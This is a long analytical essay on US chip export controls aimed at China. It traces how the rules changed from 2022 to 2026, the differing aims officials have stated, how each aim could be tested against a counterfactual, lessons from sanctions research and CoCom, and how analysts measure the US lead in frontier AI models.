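# How the Aims of US Chip Export Controls on China Determine Whether They Count as a Success

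## What the controls restrict and what officials have said they are for

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before they sell China certain advanced processors or the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first full set in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules repeatedly since. In November 2026 it extended them to much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

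People who follow the controls closely disagree about whether they have worked, in large part because they judge them by different aims. Legislators, officials and advocates have given at least five. If the US chip designer Nvidia sold more processors to Chinese companies, for example, that would be a setback for the aim of limiting China's computing power but progress towards the aim of keeping Chinese developers from turning to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the main domestic alternative.

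### AI chips, and why developers need thousands of them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialized for multiplying large grids of numbers, with many thousands of multiplications going on at once. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. To train a model, a developer runs text through it, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. The developer repeats this over trillions of words.

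One chip is of little use on its own. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and in real training a developer might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is large but well short of the largest, would take one H100 nearly 800 years. Ten thousand H100s wired together would finish it in about a month. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, but a popular service gives an enormous number of answers, and the biggest models need several chips to hold even one copy in memory.

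An AI chip's speed also depends on its memory, because the processor sits idle while it waits for data. Manufacturers therefore mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM consists of memory chips stacked in layers, with a very wide connection to the processor. Without it, a fast AI chip runs far below its rated speed.

Chips differ too much for a simple count to mean much, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak computing speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so a hundred H20s make roughly fifteen H100-equivalents. The later H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, even though it has about three-quarters more memory. A country's compute stock is the total, in H100-equivalents, of all the chips its organisations own or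 can use.

### What the controls cover

The first target is the chips themselves. In its October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new category for high-performance chips and computers that contain them. Sellers need a licence to ship anything in that category to China, and BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of refusal. The rule also covers many chips made in foreign factories if US technology or software went into them. This is important because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's AI chips.

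BIS's 2022 definition of a controlled chip depended partly on how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia designed products for China that stayed below the limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped that criterion in October 2023 and now considers a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, and BIS uses it to cover small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine in bulk.

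The H20 fell below both thresholds. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips, including the H20, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The government later eased its policy on the more powerful H200, and officials now consider applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

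The 2022 rule also covers chipmaking machines, because China could try to make the chips it cannot buy. It requires "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved are not American. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) notes that two months earlier Washington had limited sales of software for designing chips with a newer kind of transistor. In October 2023 BIS added more types of machine. It also extended the licence requirement for them beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

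The United States depends heavily on its allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment by the Washington research institute CSIS, the Dutch decision to block their export closed off, in principle, China's route to the most advanced chips. Japan has imposed its own limits.

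BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 because a Chinese factory that can produce a good processor still needs memory to put beside it. HBM now has its own entry in the official classification's category for AI chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows.

Other restrictions apply to named organisations. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions to which nobody may sell specified US goods without a licence. The first Trump administration used the list in 2019 to cut Huawei off from key US chips. The October 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese entities already on the list, four of which BIS had linked to supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Malay Mail (2025) reports that 36 more Chinese companies were added in December 2022, and Ward and Fitch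 (2024), writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, report another 140 in December 2024. Companies can also be restricted because of their nationality. In guidance of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going.

For a long time, the controls did not cover remote access, which means using computing power in someone else's data centre instead of owning the chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, even though shipping the same chips to Shanghai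 required a licence.

The November 2026 rule narrows this opening but does not ban rental outright. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each.

The main steps, including one rule that BIS issued and then never enforced, came in this order:

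| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, chipmaking machines and support by US persons | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | New definition of a controlled chip; more machines and more countries | CSET; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| December 2024 | HBM added; 140 more Chinese companies restricted | Ward and Fitch, for the companies |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing system in tiers, with controls on the parameters of some AI models | Morrison Foerster |
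| April–May 2025 | New restrictions on some AI chips; BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Miller & Chevalier |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Remote access covered; licences for five more countries; most of the AI Diffusion Rule formally removed | Morrison Foerster |

### The aims that Congress and officials have stated

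The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which predates them. The Act's statement of policy, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows the government to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential" and so harm US national security. It also allows restrictions where necessary to advance US foreign policy, which under the Act includes protecting human rights. The purposes Congress listed include keeping goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction and preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States.

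Under the same statement, officials may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary. Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Officials must therefore keep evaluating how the controls affect that competitiveness. Congress also cautioned that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere.

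Congress did not rank these objectives. It wrote that officials may use their authority only to further all of them. An official who wants to deny China a chip and a colleague who wants Nvidia to sell it can both quote the Act. Congress also did not attach a number or a date to any objective, so the Act does not specify a level of Chinese capability at which the policy would have succeeded or failed.

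Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, stated a more specific aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip rule. In the prepared text of his speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he described the older policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He considered this no longer adequate and said that for certain foundational technologies, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

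His examples of those technologies were advanced logic and memory chips, so on the plain wording he was calling for a lead in semiconductors. Elsewhere in the speech he named AI as one of the computing technologies that would matter most, and much of the later debate has reasonably extended the phrase to AI models. But this changes what an observer has to measure, because a lead in chips is measured in manufacturing generations, while the frontier lead is the time by which the best US models precede Chinese models of equal capability. Sullivan also said the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could go beyond their usual preventive role, harming an adversary and over time helping to "degrade their battlefield capabilities".

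In explaining the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security focused instead on the Chinese military and hardly mentioned a race between AI companies. The agency said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate; to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming; and to run calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Its other reason was surveillance with AI tools that process huge quantities of data to monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

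These aims concern particular users and uses, yet BIS wrote a control that covers nearly every buyer in China. It justified this by citing what it called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and commerce. Earlier controls on US persons generally applied only where the person knew that the work contributed to a forbidden use. That test catches very little if civilian and military buyers are hard to tell apart. BIS therefore required a licence for support of advanced chip production even where the American supplier could not establish the precise end use, and it controlled the chips by their performance.

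Anyone who accepts this reasoning therefore has to watch both what the Chinese military does with AI and how much computing power China has in total. In the same document, BIS wrote that it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or to develop AI further "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". That purpose is close to limiting China's total computing power, but the quoted words restrict it to certain uses. On chipmaking machines, BIS applied no such restriction and called a Chinese ability to produce advanced chips at home contrary to US interests in itself. China's government has never accepted the official reasons. In 2022 it said that Washington was trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", in Malay Mail's translation.

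By the end of 2023 the emphasis had moved towards AI models. Early that December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS, asked for more money to enforce the controls. Martin's *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023) takes its title from the reason she gave. She was more specific on 11 December, in a Reuters interview carried in the Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023). She said Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would serve commercial purposes, but it could not sell the most powerful ones, "which would enable China to train their frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

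The remark caused some confusion among companies that had understood the controls as a military measure. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes that confusion and reports that Raimondo said the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". In the Reuters wording, she described chips that the government would withhold because of what they make possible, whereas here she named an outcome inside China. A single Chinese frontier model would show that the government had failed to achieve that outcome. The Reuters wording is probably more reliable, because it includes the phrase about frontier models within a longer quotation.

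A year later Raimondo seemed to have less faith in the idea. In one of her last interviews in office, she told Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*, that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing and research in the United States, "matters more than export controls". She still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from China, but regarded the controls as "speed bumps" and said that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead of it. This view is compatible with Sullivan's aim, since a country can lengthen its lead by advancing faster as well as by slowing its rival, but it is harder to reconcile with the aim of preventing Chinese frontier models.

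Officials later added two commercial aims. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for its November 2026 rule, that it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

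An observer would look at a different quantity to judge each of the five aims. In the last row, "the US technology stack" means US chips and the software, cloud services and models that depend on them.

| Aim | Where it appears | Measure it implies | Direction that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the US lead as large as possible | Sullivan, September 2022 | Frontier lead, in months | Longer |
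| Limit the computing power with which China can develop advanced AI | October 2022 rule; Raimondo, December 2023 | China's compute stock, owned and rented, in H100-equivalents | Smaller |
| Keep advanced computing from China's military and weapons programmes | 2018 Act; October 2022 rule | The Chinese military's use of AI | Less use, or less capable use |
| Keep China's developers on US chips | Lutnick, July 2025 | Huawei's share of the Chinese AI chip market | Lower |
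| Spread US technology worldwide | BIS, November 2026 | Share of the world that runs on the US technology stack | Higher |

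## How an aim becomes a test of success

A direction such as "longer" or "smaller" does not settle whether the controls are working. An official who wants China's compute stock to be smaller still has to say what it should be smaller than, by what date, and how much the United States should be willing to lose in exchange. Until then, two people can read the same figure, reach opposite verdicts and both have a case. The claim that the controls are working becomes true or false only when the person making it has fixed five things:

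1. The aim, which is the state of the world that the controls are supposed to bring about.
2. The measure, which is the quantity that an observer reads to see how far the aim has been met.
3. The counterfactual, which is the value that quantity would have had without the controls.
4. The time horizon, which is the date by which the aim should be met.
5. The acceptable cost, which is the most that the United States is prepared to give up for the result.

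Some official aims have been easier to test than others. In the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer chips, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. An observer could check that against the chips that Chinese factories produced. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" is compatible with a lead of any size, so the only way to test it is to ask whether a different policy would have produced a larger one.

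### A worked example

The effect of the controls on any measure is a difference:

effect = observed value − counterfactual value

Here is an example with invented numbers. China's compute stock is 1 million H100-equivalents when the US government introduces controls, and 3 million three years later. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought freely from Nvidia and the stock would have reached 8 million. The effect of the controls is therefore 3 million − 8 million, or −5 million. Chinese developers have 62.5 per cent less computing power than they would have had, even though the tripling of China's stock sounds like a failure of the controls.

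Whether that counts as success depends on what officials set out to do. Suppose they had promised that within three years the controls would leave China with less than half the computing power it would otherwise have, and would cost US companies no more than $30 billion in lost sales. A stock of 3 million is less than half of 8 million, so it meets the first target. If lost sales came to $20 billion, the controls also met the second target and therefore succeeded.

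Nobody can observe the 8 million, though, and the verdict depends on it. The observed stock is 3 million in every row of this table:

| Stock without the controls | Effect of the controls | Change from the counterfactual | Less than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | −5 million | −62.5% | Yes |
| 3.5 million | −0.5 million | −14% | No |
| 2.5 million | +0.5 million | +20% | No |

In the last row the controls backfired. That could happen if they alarmed the Chinese government into subsidising domestic chipmakers, who then produced more than the country had lost in imports. CSIS describes a milder reaction to the restrictions of the early 2000s, which encouraged China to try harder to build its own chip industry. A counterfactual therefore has to leave out both the controls and China's response to them, and keep everything that would have happened anyway. The problem of attribution is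 working out how much of a change the controls caused.

Whether the controls count as a success also depends on when they are judged. Suppose Chinese factories catch up, so that after six years China has 12 million H100-equivalents, the same number it would have had without the controls. Someone judging in year three would have reported a success, while someone judging in year six would find only a delay. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes roughly this view of the real controls, arguing that they can delay China's technological progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership.

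A delay may be enough for officials if something important happens during it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, how effective the controls are depends on whether AI that transforms the economy arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. In the example, China is far short of computing power in year three but has made up the shortfall by year six. The controls would look very good if transformative AI came in year three, but useless if it came in year ten.

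Costs are also hard to attribute. In 1999, for example, Congress passed a law tightening controls on satellite exports to keep the technology from China, and European manufacturers gained business as a result. The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the magazine of the American diplomats' professional association, reports that the US share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, and presents the fall as a consequence of the controls. But the 1995 figure predates the law by four years, so part of the decline may have come earlier and for other reasons. A proper estimate would compare the 25 per cent with the share US companies would have held in 2005 under the old rules.

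### The older debate on economic sanctions

Long before anyone restricted AI chips, political scientists were arguing about these problems in the study of economic sanctions, the use of trade or financial restrictions to influence another country. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) lists several famous cases, from Mussolini's Italy to Iraq, that some studies judged successes and others failures.

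The most widely used attempt to settle the matter with data is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a catalogue of cases that began in the 1980s. For its third edition, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They give each case two marks from 1 to 4. The first is for the policy result: 1 if the country imposing the sanctions failed, 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, 3 if the country partly achieved its goals, and 4 if it largely or entirely achieved them. The second is for the sanctions' contribution to that result: 1 if negative, 2 if little or none, 3 if substantial, and 4 if decisive. They multiply the two marks and count a score of 9 or more as a success.

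Because the two scores are multiplied, a case needs at least a 3 on both scales to reach the 9 required for success. A government that achieved everything it wanted, but with little help from its sanctions, scores 4 × 2 = 8 and falls short. The contribution score stands in for a counterfactual, but it is a matter of judgement, as Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge. They rely heavily on what earlier scholars concluded about each case. About a third of the cases in their successive editions count as successes.

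In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that the second edition had found among 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason to concede. He accepted five of the 40. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes or otherwise did not qualify as sanctions, and that three could not be determined either way.

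The two sides disagree, for example, about Rhodesia, where Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on the white minority government in 1965 and white rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues score the case 4 × 3 = 12. Pape replies that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese military aid. Both sides accept the outcome but disagree about whether white rule would have ended when it did without the sanctions, which no scoring system can determine.

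The later edition came somewhat closer to Pape's view on individual cases. India's sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948 had previously counted as a success, although Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in four days. In the third edition the case scores 8, just below the threshold for success, while Rhodesia still scores 12.

Pape's figure of five successes is of little use in judging the prospects of chip controls, because he would not class most of those controls as sanctions. He defines sanctions as inflicting economic pain until the target changes its behaviour. Withholding particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military is a "strategic embargo", which can succeed without any concession from the rival. The October 2022 rule fits that description much better. Pape's insistence on ruling out other explanations applies to both sanctions and embargoes.

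David Baldwin argued in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, published two years after Pape's article, that the dispute over success rates left out most of what a government needs to know. Policymakers want to know how effective sanctions will be, for which goals and against whom, at what cost, and compared with which alternatives. A success rate alone can't show whether sanctions were wise, because that also depends on whether another option would have done better and whether the goal was worth the cost.

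Baldwin also separated two questions that people often confuse, whether a policy worked and whether the government should have chosen it. Someone might accept that the chip controls reduced China's computing power and still think Washington should have relied more on subsidies for American factories and research. Raimondo came close to this position when she said the CHIPS and Science Act mattered more than export controls. Testing this position would require comparing what each policy achieved for the same cost.

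Baldwin counted imposing costs on the target as a form of success in itself. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and you buy a bulletproof vest to protect yourself. The enemy has wasted his money if your vest was cheap and invested it very well if your vest was expensive. By this reasoning, whatever China spends on replacing American chips counts in favor of the controls, even if the replacements work.

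Pape had already criticized an earlier version of the idea. Almost any sanction costs its target something, so by Baldwin's standard sanctions could hardly ever fail, and a claim that no evidence could contradict explains nothing. I think this is a good objection to treating any cost as success. It is weaker against a claim that specifies the size of the cost beforehand, because a prediction that the controls will force China to spend a certain sum by a certain year could turn out to be false.

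### The Cold War precedent

The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members wanted to keep militarily useful technology from Moscow while other trade went on. In tense periods, such as the Korean War and the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, US officials pressed to weaken the Soviet "war economy" as a whole, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that they then wanted to control goods well beyond the military sphere. Success at the first aim would show in Soviet weapons and success at the second in Soviet industrial output, so a sale of harmless factory equipment would be a setback only for the second. How well CoCom did also depends on how ambitious its aim is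 taken to be. The Soviet Union remained a military rival for four decades, but the West kept its lead in advanced military technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of that lead to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it obtained. Hufbauer and colleagues, who treat CoCom as an attempt to impair military potential, score it 3 for the result and 2 for CoCom's contribution to it. They multiply the two scores, and the total of 6 counts as a failure on their scale even though the goal was partly achieved.

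Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, judged in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. He measured the lead in time, as people do in today's debate about AI models. But his estimate does not show how much of the lead came from the controls, which could have been most of it or only a few months. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for military purposes.

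### Who has applied these tests to chips

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas, then a researcher there, warned that without well-defined measures of success, analysts suffer from "analytical whiplash", praising the controls one month and condemning them the next. He said they also engage in "legibility theater", counting what is easy to count instead of what matters. His main example was the national total of AI chips. He argued that China could have far fewer chips than the United States and still gather enough in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American laboratories.

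Harithas wanted to judge the controls over two time horizons. In the near term, he thought, China could build large enough clusters from smuggled chips, weaker versions designed for the Chinese market and domestic products. Later, if a single training run required millions of chips, these sources would no longer be enough. On his account, Chinese success in the first few years would not be evidence that the controls had failed in the long run. He also criticised analysts for treating China as a static opponent and so overlooking how its planners might change course.

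Harithas's preferred measure, the largest cluster that one Chinese developer can use, may be a better guide to frontier training than the national total, but outsiders will often have to guess at it, whereas they can estimate the national total from shipments and factory output. Harithas himself expected China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps inside industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, and thought the United States might discover major advances only one or two years late. His long horizon also creates a risk that no Chinese success will ever count against the controls, unless someone names the year from which successes count.

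In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) write that policy has yet to resolve what end state the controls are meant to reach and how to measure success. The aim might be to slow China's technological progress, keep AI out of its military, preserve the US lead or make China depend on American technology in the long term. They add that the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip left it unclear whether the US government wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance or merely shape the conditions in which it develops.

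These differences change the verdict in the invented example above. If officials wanted to cap China's compute stock at 2 million H100-equivalents, they failed, because it reached 3 million, regardless of what it would have reached without the controls. If they wanted to slow its growth, they succeeded, because it would otherwise have reached 8 million. If they wanted to shape how China develops, success depends on whose chips they were and who was using them, not on the total.

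Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, came closer than either to a full scorecard. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he assessed three things and reached three different results:

| What Miller assessed | His finding in July 2025 | What he compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| China's ability to make chips | Controls on chipmaking machines slowed it significantly | China with free access to the machines |
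| The quality of Chinese AI models | Controls did not seriously slow improvement | US models |
| China's share of AI infrastructure abroad | Controls limited it severely | Partly, a China able to produce chips at scale |

The finding on chipmaking is the strongest, because Miller spelled out what would have happened without the controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under US pressure. It would probably have bought many more with public money and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Everything after the first machine is conjecture, but a specialist can check each step. For instance, SMIC might have struggled to run the machines well, in which case the controls had less effect.

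Miller's conclusion about models rests on a weaker comparison. He found that Chinese models scored about as well as American ones on standard tests, and inferred that the controls had not held them back much. A narrow gap cannot show that by itself, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner, or moved ahead, with all the chips they wanted. Miller quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the controls did affect Chinese models.

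Official figures on the chip controls can have the same gap. Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year, AI Frontiers reports. A low number is welcome to anyone who wants China to have less computing power, but it cannot show how much the controls achieved without an estimate of what Huawei would have produced with unrestricted access to foreign machines and factories. The 2018 Act does require officials to keep evaluating how controls affect American competitiveness, but that concerns their economic cost. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the effectiveness of US export controls has seldom been rigorously evaluated in the 75 years Washington has used them.

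### When the aim changes

An official who can change the aim after seeing the results never has to admit failure. If the aim is to stop China from developing frontier models and Chinese companies develop some anyway, the official can say the real purpose was to limit how many chips they had to run those models. If the number of chips then grows quickly, the official can say the purpose was to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, which more Nvidia sales would help achieve. Some of the five aims call for selling China more chips and others for selling it fewer, so almost any sales figure will suit one of them.

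Baldwin thought politicians were always tempted to announce a modest goal in public while hoping for a larger one, so that they could later declare victory. He held that scholars should judge a policy by the goals its makers really had, and that recommending a different goal does not explain how to achieve the original one. That standard is hard to apply to the chip controls because several officials in two administrations shaped them and probably did not all want the same thing.

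A reasonable reply is that aims should change when the technology does. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses a January 2026 article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman. They wrote that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, and China is racing towards it, they favour controls as tight as the government can enforce. If progress levels off, the case for such controls is weaker. An official who changed policy after learning which of these was true would be responding to evidence.

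Baldwin noted that most goals are means to something further, so it can be sensible to question a goal when it no longer serves its purpose. Most supporters of a limit on China's computing power, for example, want it because they expect computing power to produce capable AI. If developers found ways to build equally capable models with a hundredth of the chips, the limit would lose much of its point, even if the government still kept China within it.

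One way to tell a proper change of aim from an evasion is to look at the reason for it. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, US officials used to adjust export controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, when technical developments reduced a risk or when new threats appeared, and did not use them as leverage in negotiations. An outsider can check each of those reasons, and they do not include a poor result under the old aim.

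When a policy's aim changes, analysts can also still judge the earlier period by the earlier aim. Hufbauer and colleagues did this for US policy towards Cuba, whose goals changed over four decades from compensation for seized property to overthrowing the government, then to stopping Cuban military ventures abroad, and finally to bringing democracy to the island. They split the case into separate observations and scored each against its own goal. For chips, this would mean judging the October 2022 controls, up to the date the policy changed, by the aims officials gave at the time, and judging the later H200 sales by whether they kept Chinese developers using American chips.

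## The length of the US lead in frontier AI

Figures published in 2026 put the US lead anywhere from about one month to about eight, mostly because analysts disagree about when a Chinese model counts as equal to an American one. This disagreement makes it harder to check Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which otherwise looks like the easiest of the five to check because models' release dates are public.

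### From test scores to months

In the basic calculation of the US lead, an analyst puts all the models on one capability scale, finds the date when a US model first reached the level of the best Chinese model, and counts the time since then.

Building the scale is the hard part. Developers rarely run the same tests on their models, and once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way round this, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from exam research, where psychologists compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

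p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as results from other models link their tests. The ECI applies this idea to whole benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and adds a second number for each benchmark to describe how steeply scores rise with capability. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

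Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model hardly ever has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can date the match from the first US model that scored higher, which gives a shorter lag, or from the last one that scored lower, which gives a longer lag. The other option is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure how far apart in time the lines are. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, did all three for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. These are the lags in months:

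| Scale | Next US model above | Next US model below | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

On the first index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had surpassed K3's score 37 days before K3 appeared. The trend lines give a longer lag because K3 scored above the line through earlier Chinese models. The trend is a better measure of the lag if K3 was an unusually good release, but it will be slow to reflect the change if Chinese progress really has sped up.

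The choice of scale matters more here than the choice of rule. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI gives more credit for hard tests, and K3 did poorly on difficult mathematics.

Estimates of the lead also depend on the date analysts choose for the measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's parameters. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the same calculation gives 52 days for that date. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day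 until the next Chinese release reduces it, so an average over many months is more informative than the figure on any one date.

All these figures describe past gaps, so an official who wants to know how long a US advantage will last needs a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. That lag now looks too long. By Raschka's scores, K3.1 Pro had already passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview, though Raschka uses a different index.

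### Months and points

Some analysts report the lead as a gap in score. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, for example, puts the best US model just 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret on most capability scales because the scales have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's ECI score would leave the point gaps between models unchanged but shrink every percentage gap.

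The same gap in points also represents different amounts of time in different periods. GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and scored about 8 points higher on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By Raschka's dates, Anthropic gained those 8 points in little more than two months.

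The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. If Chinese models have stayed seven months behind the whole time, they are now further behind in ability than they were in 2023. The gap in ability is what mainly matters to a company choosing between two models, while the lag in months matters to a government that wants time to prepare for a new capability.

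### Chinese models against American ones

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. For each day, Epoch measures the time since the leading US model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal, and then averages the results. The data run to December 2025.

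Small changes in the scores can change the estimated lag a lot. In those data, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 was about 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about seven and a half months. By May 2026, Epoch had re-estimated its scores, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December, had moved from 2.2 points below o3 to 0.8 below. Under the one-point rule, it now counts as equal to o3, so the comparison moves to a later US model, probably GPT-5, and the lag on 1 December falls to less than four months. Epoch's average is more reliable than the figure for any single day, but this example is a good reason not to read much into a change of two or three months.

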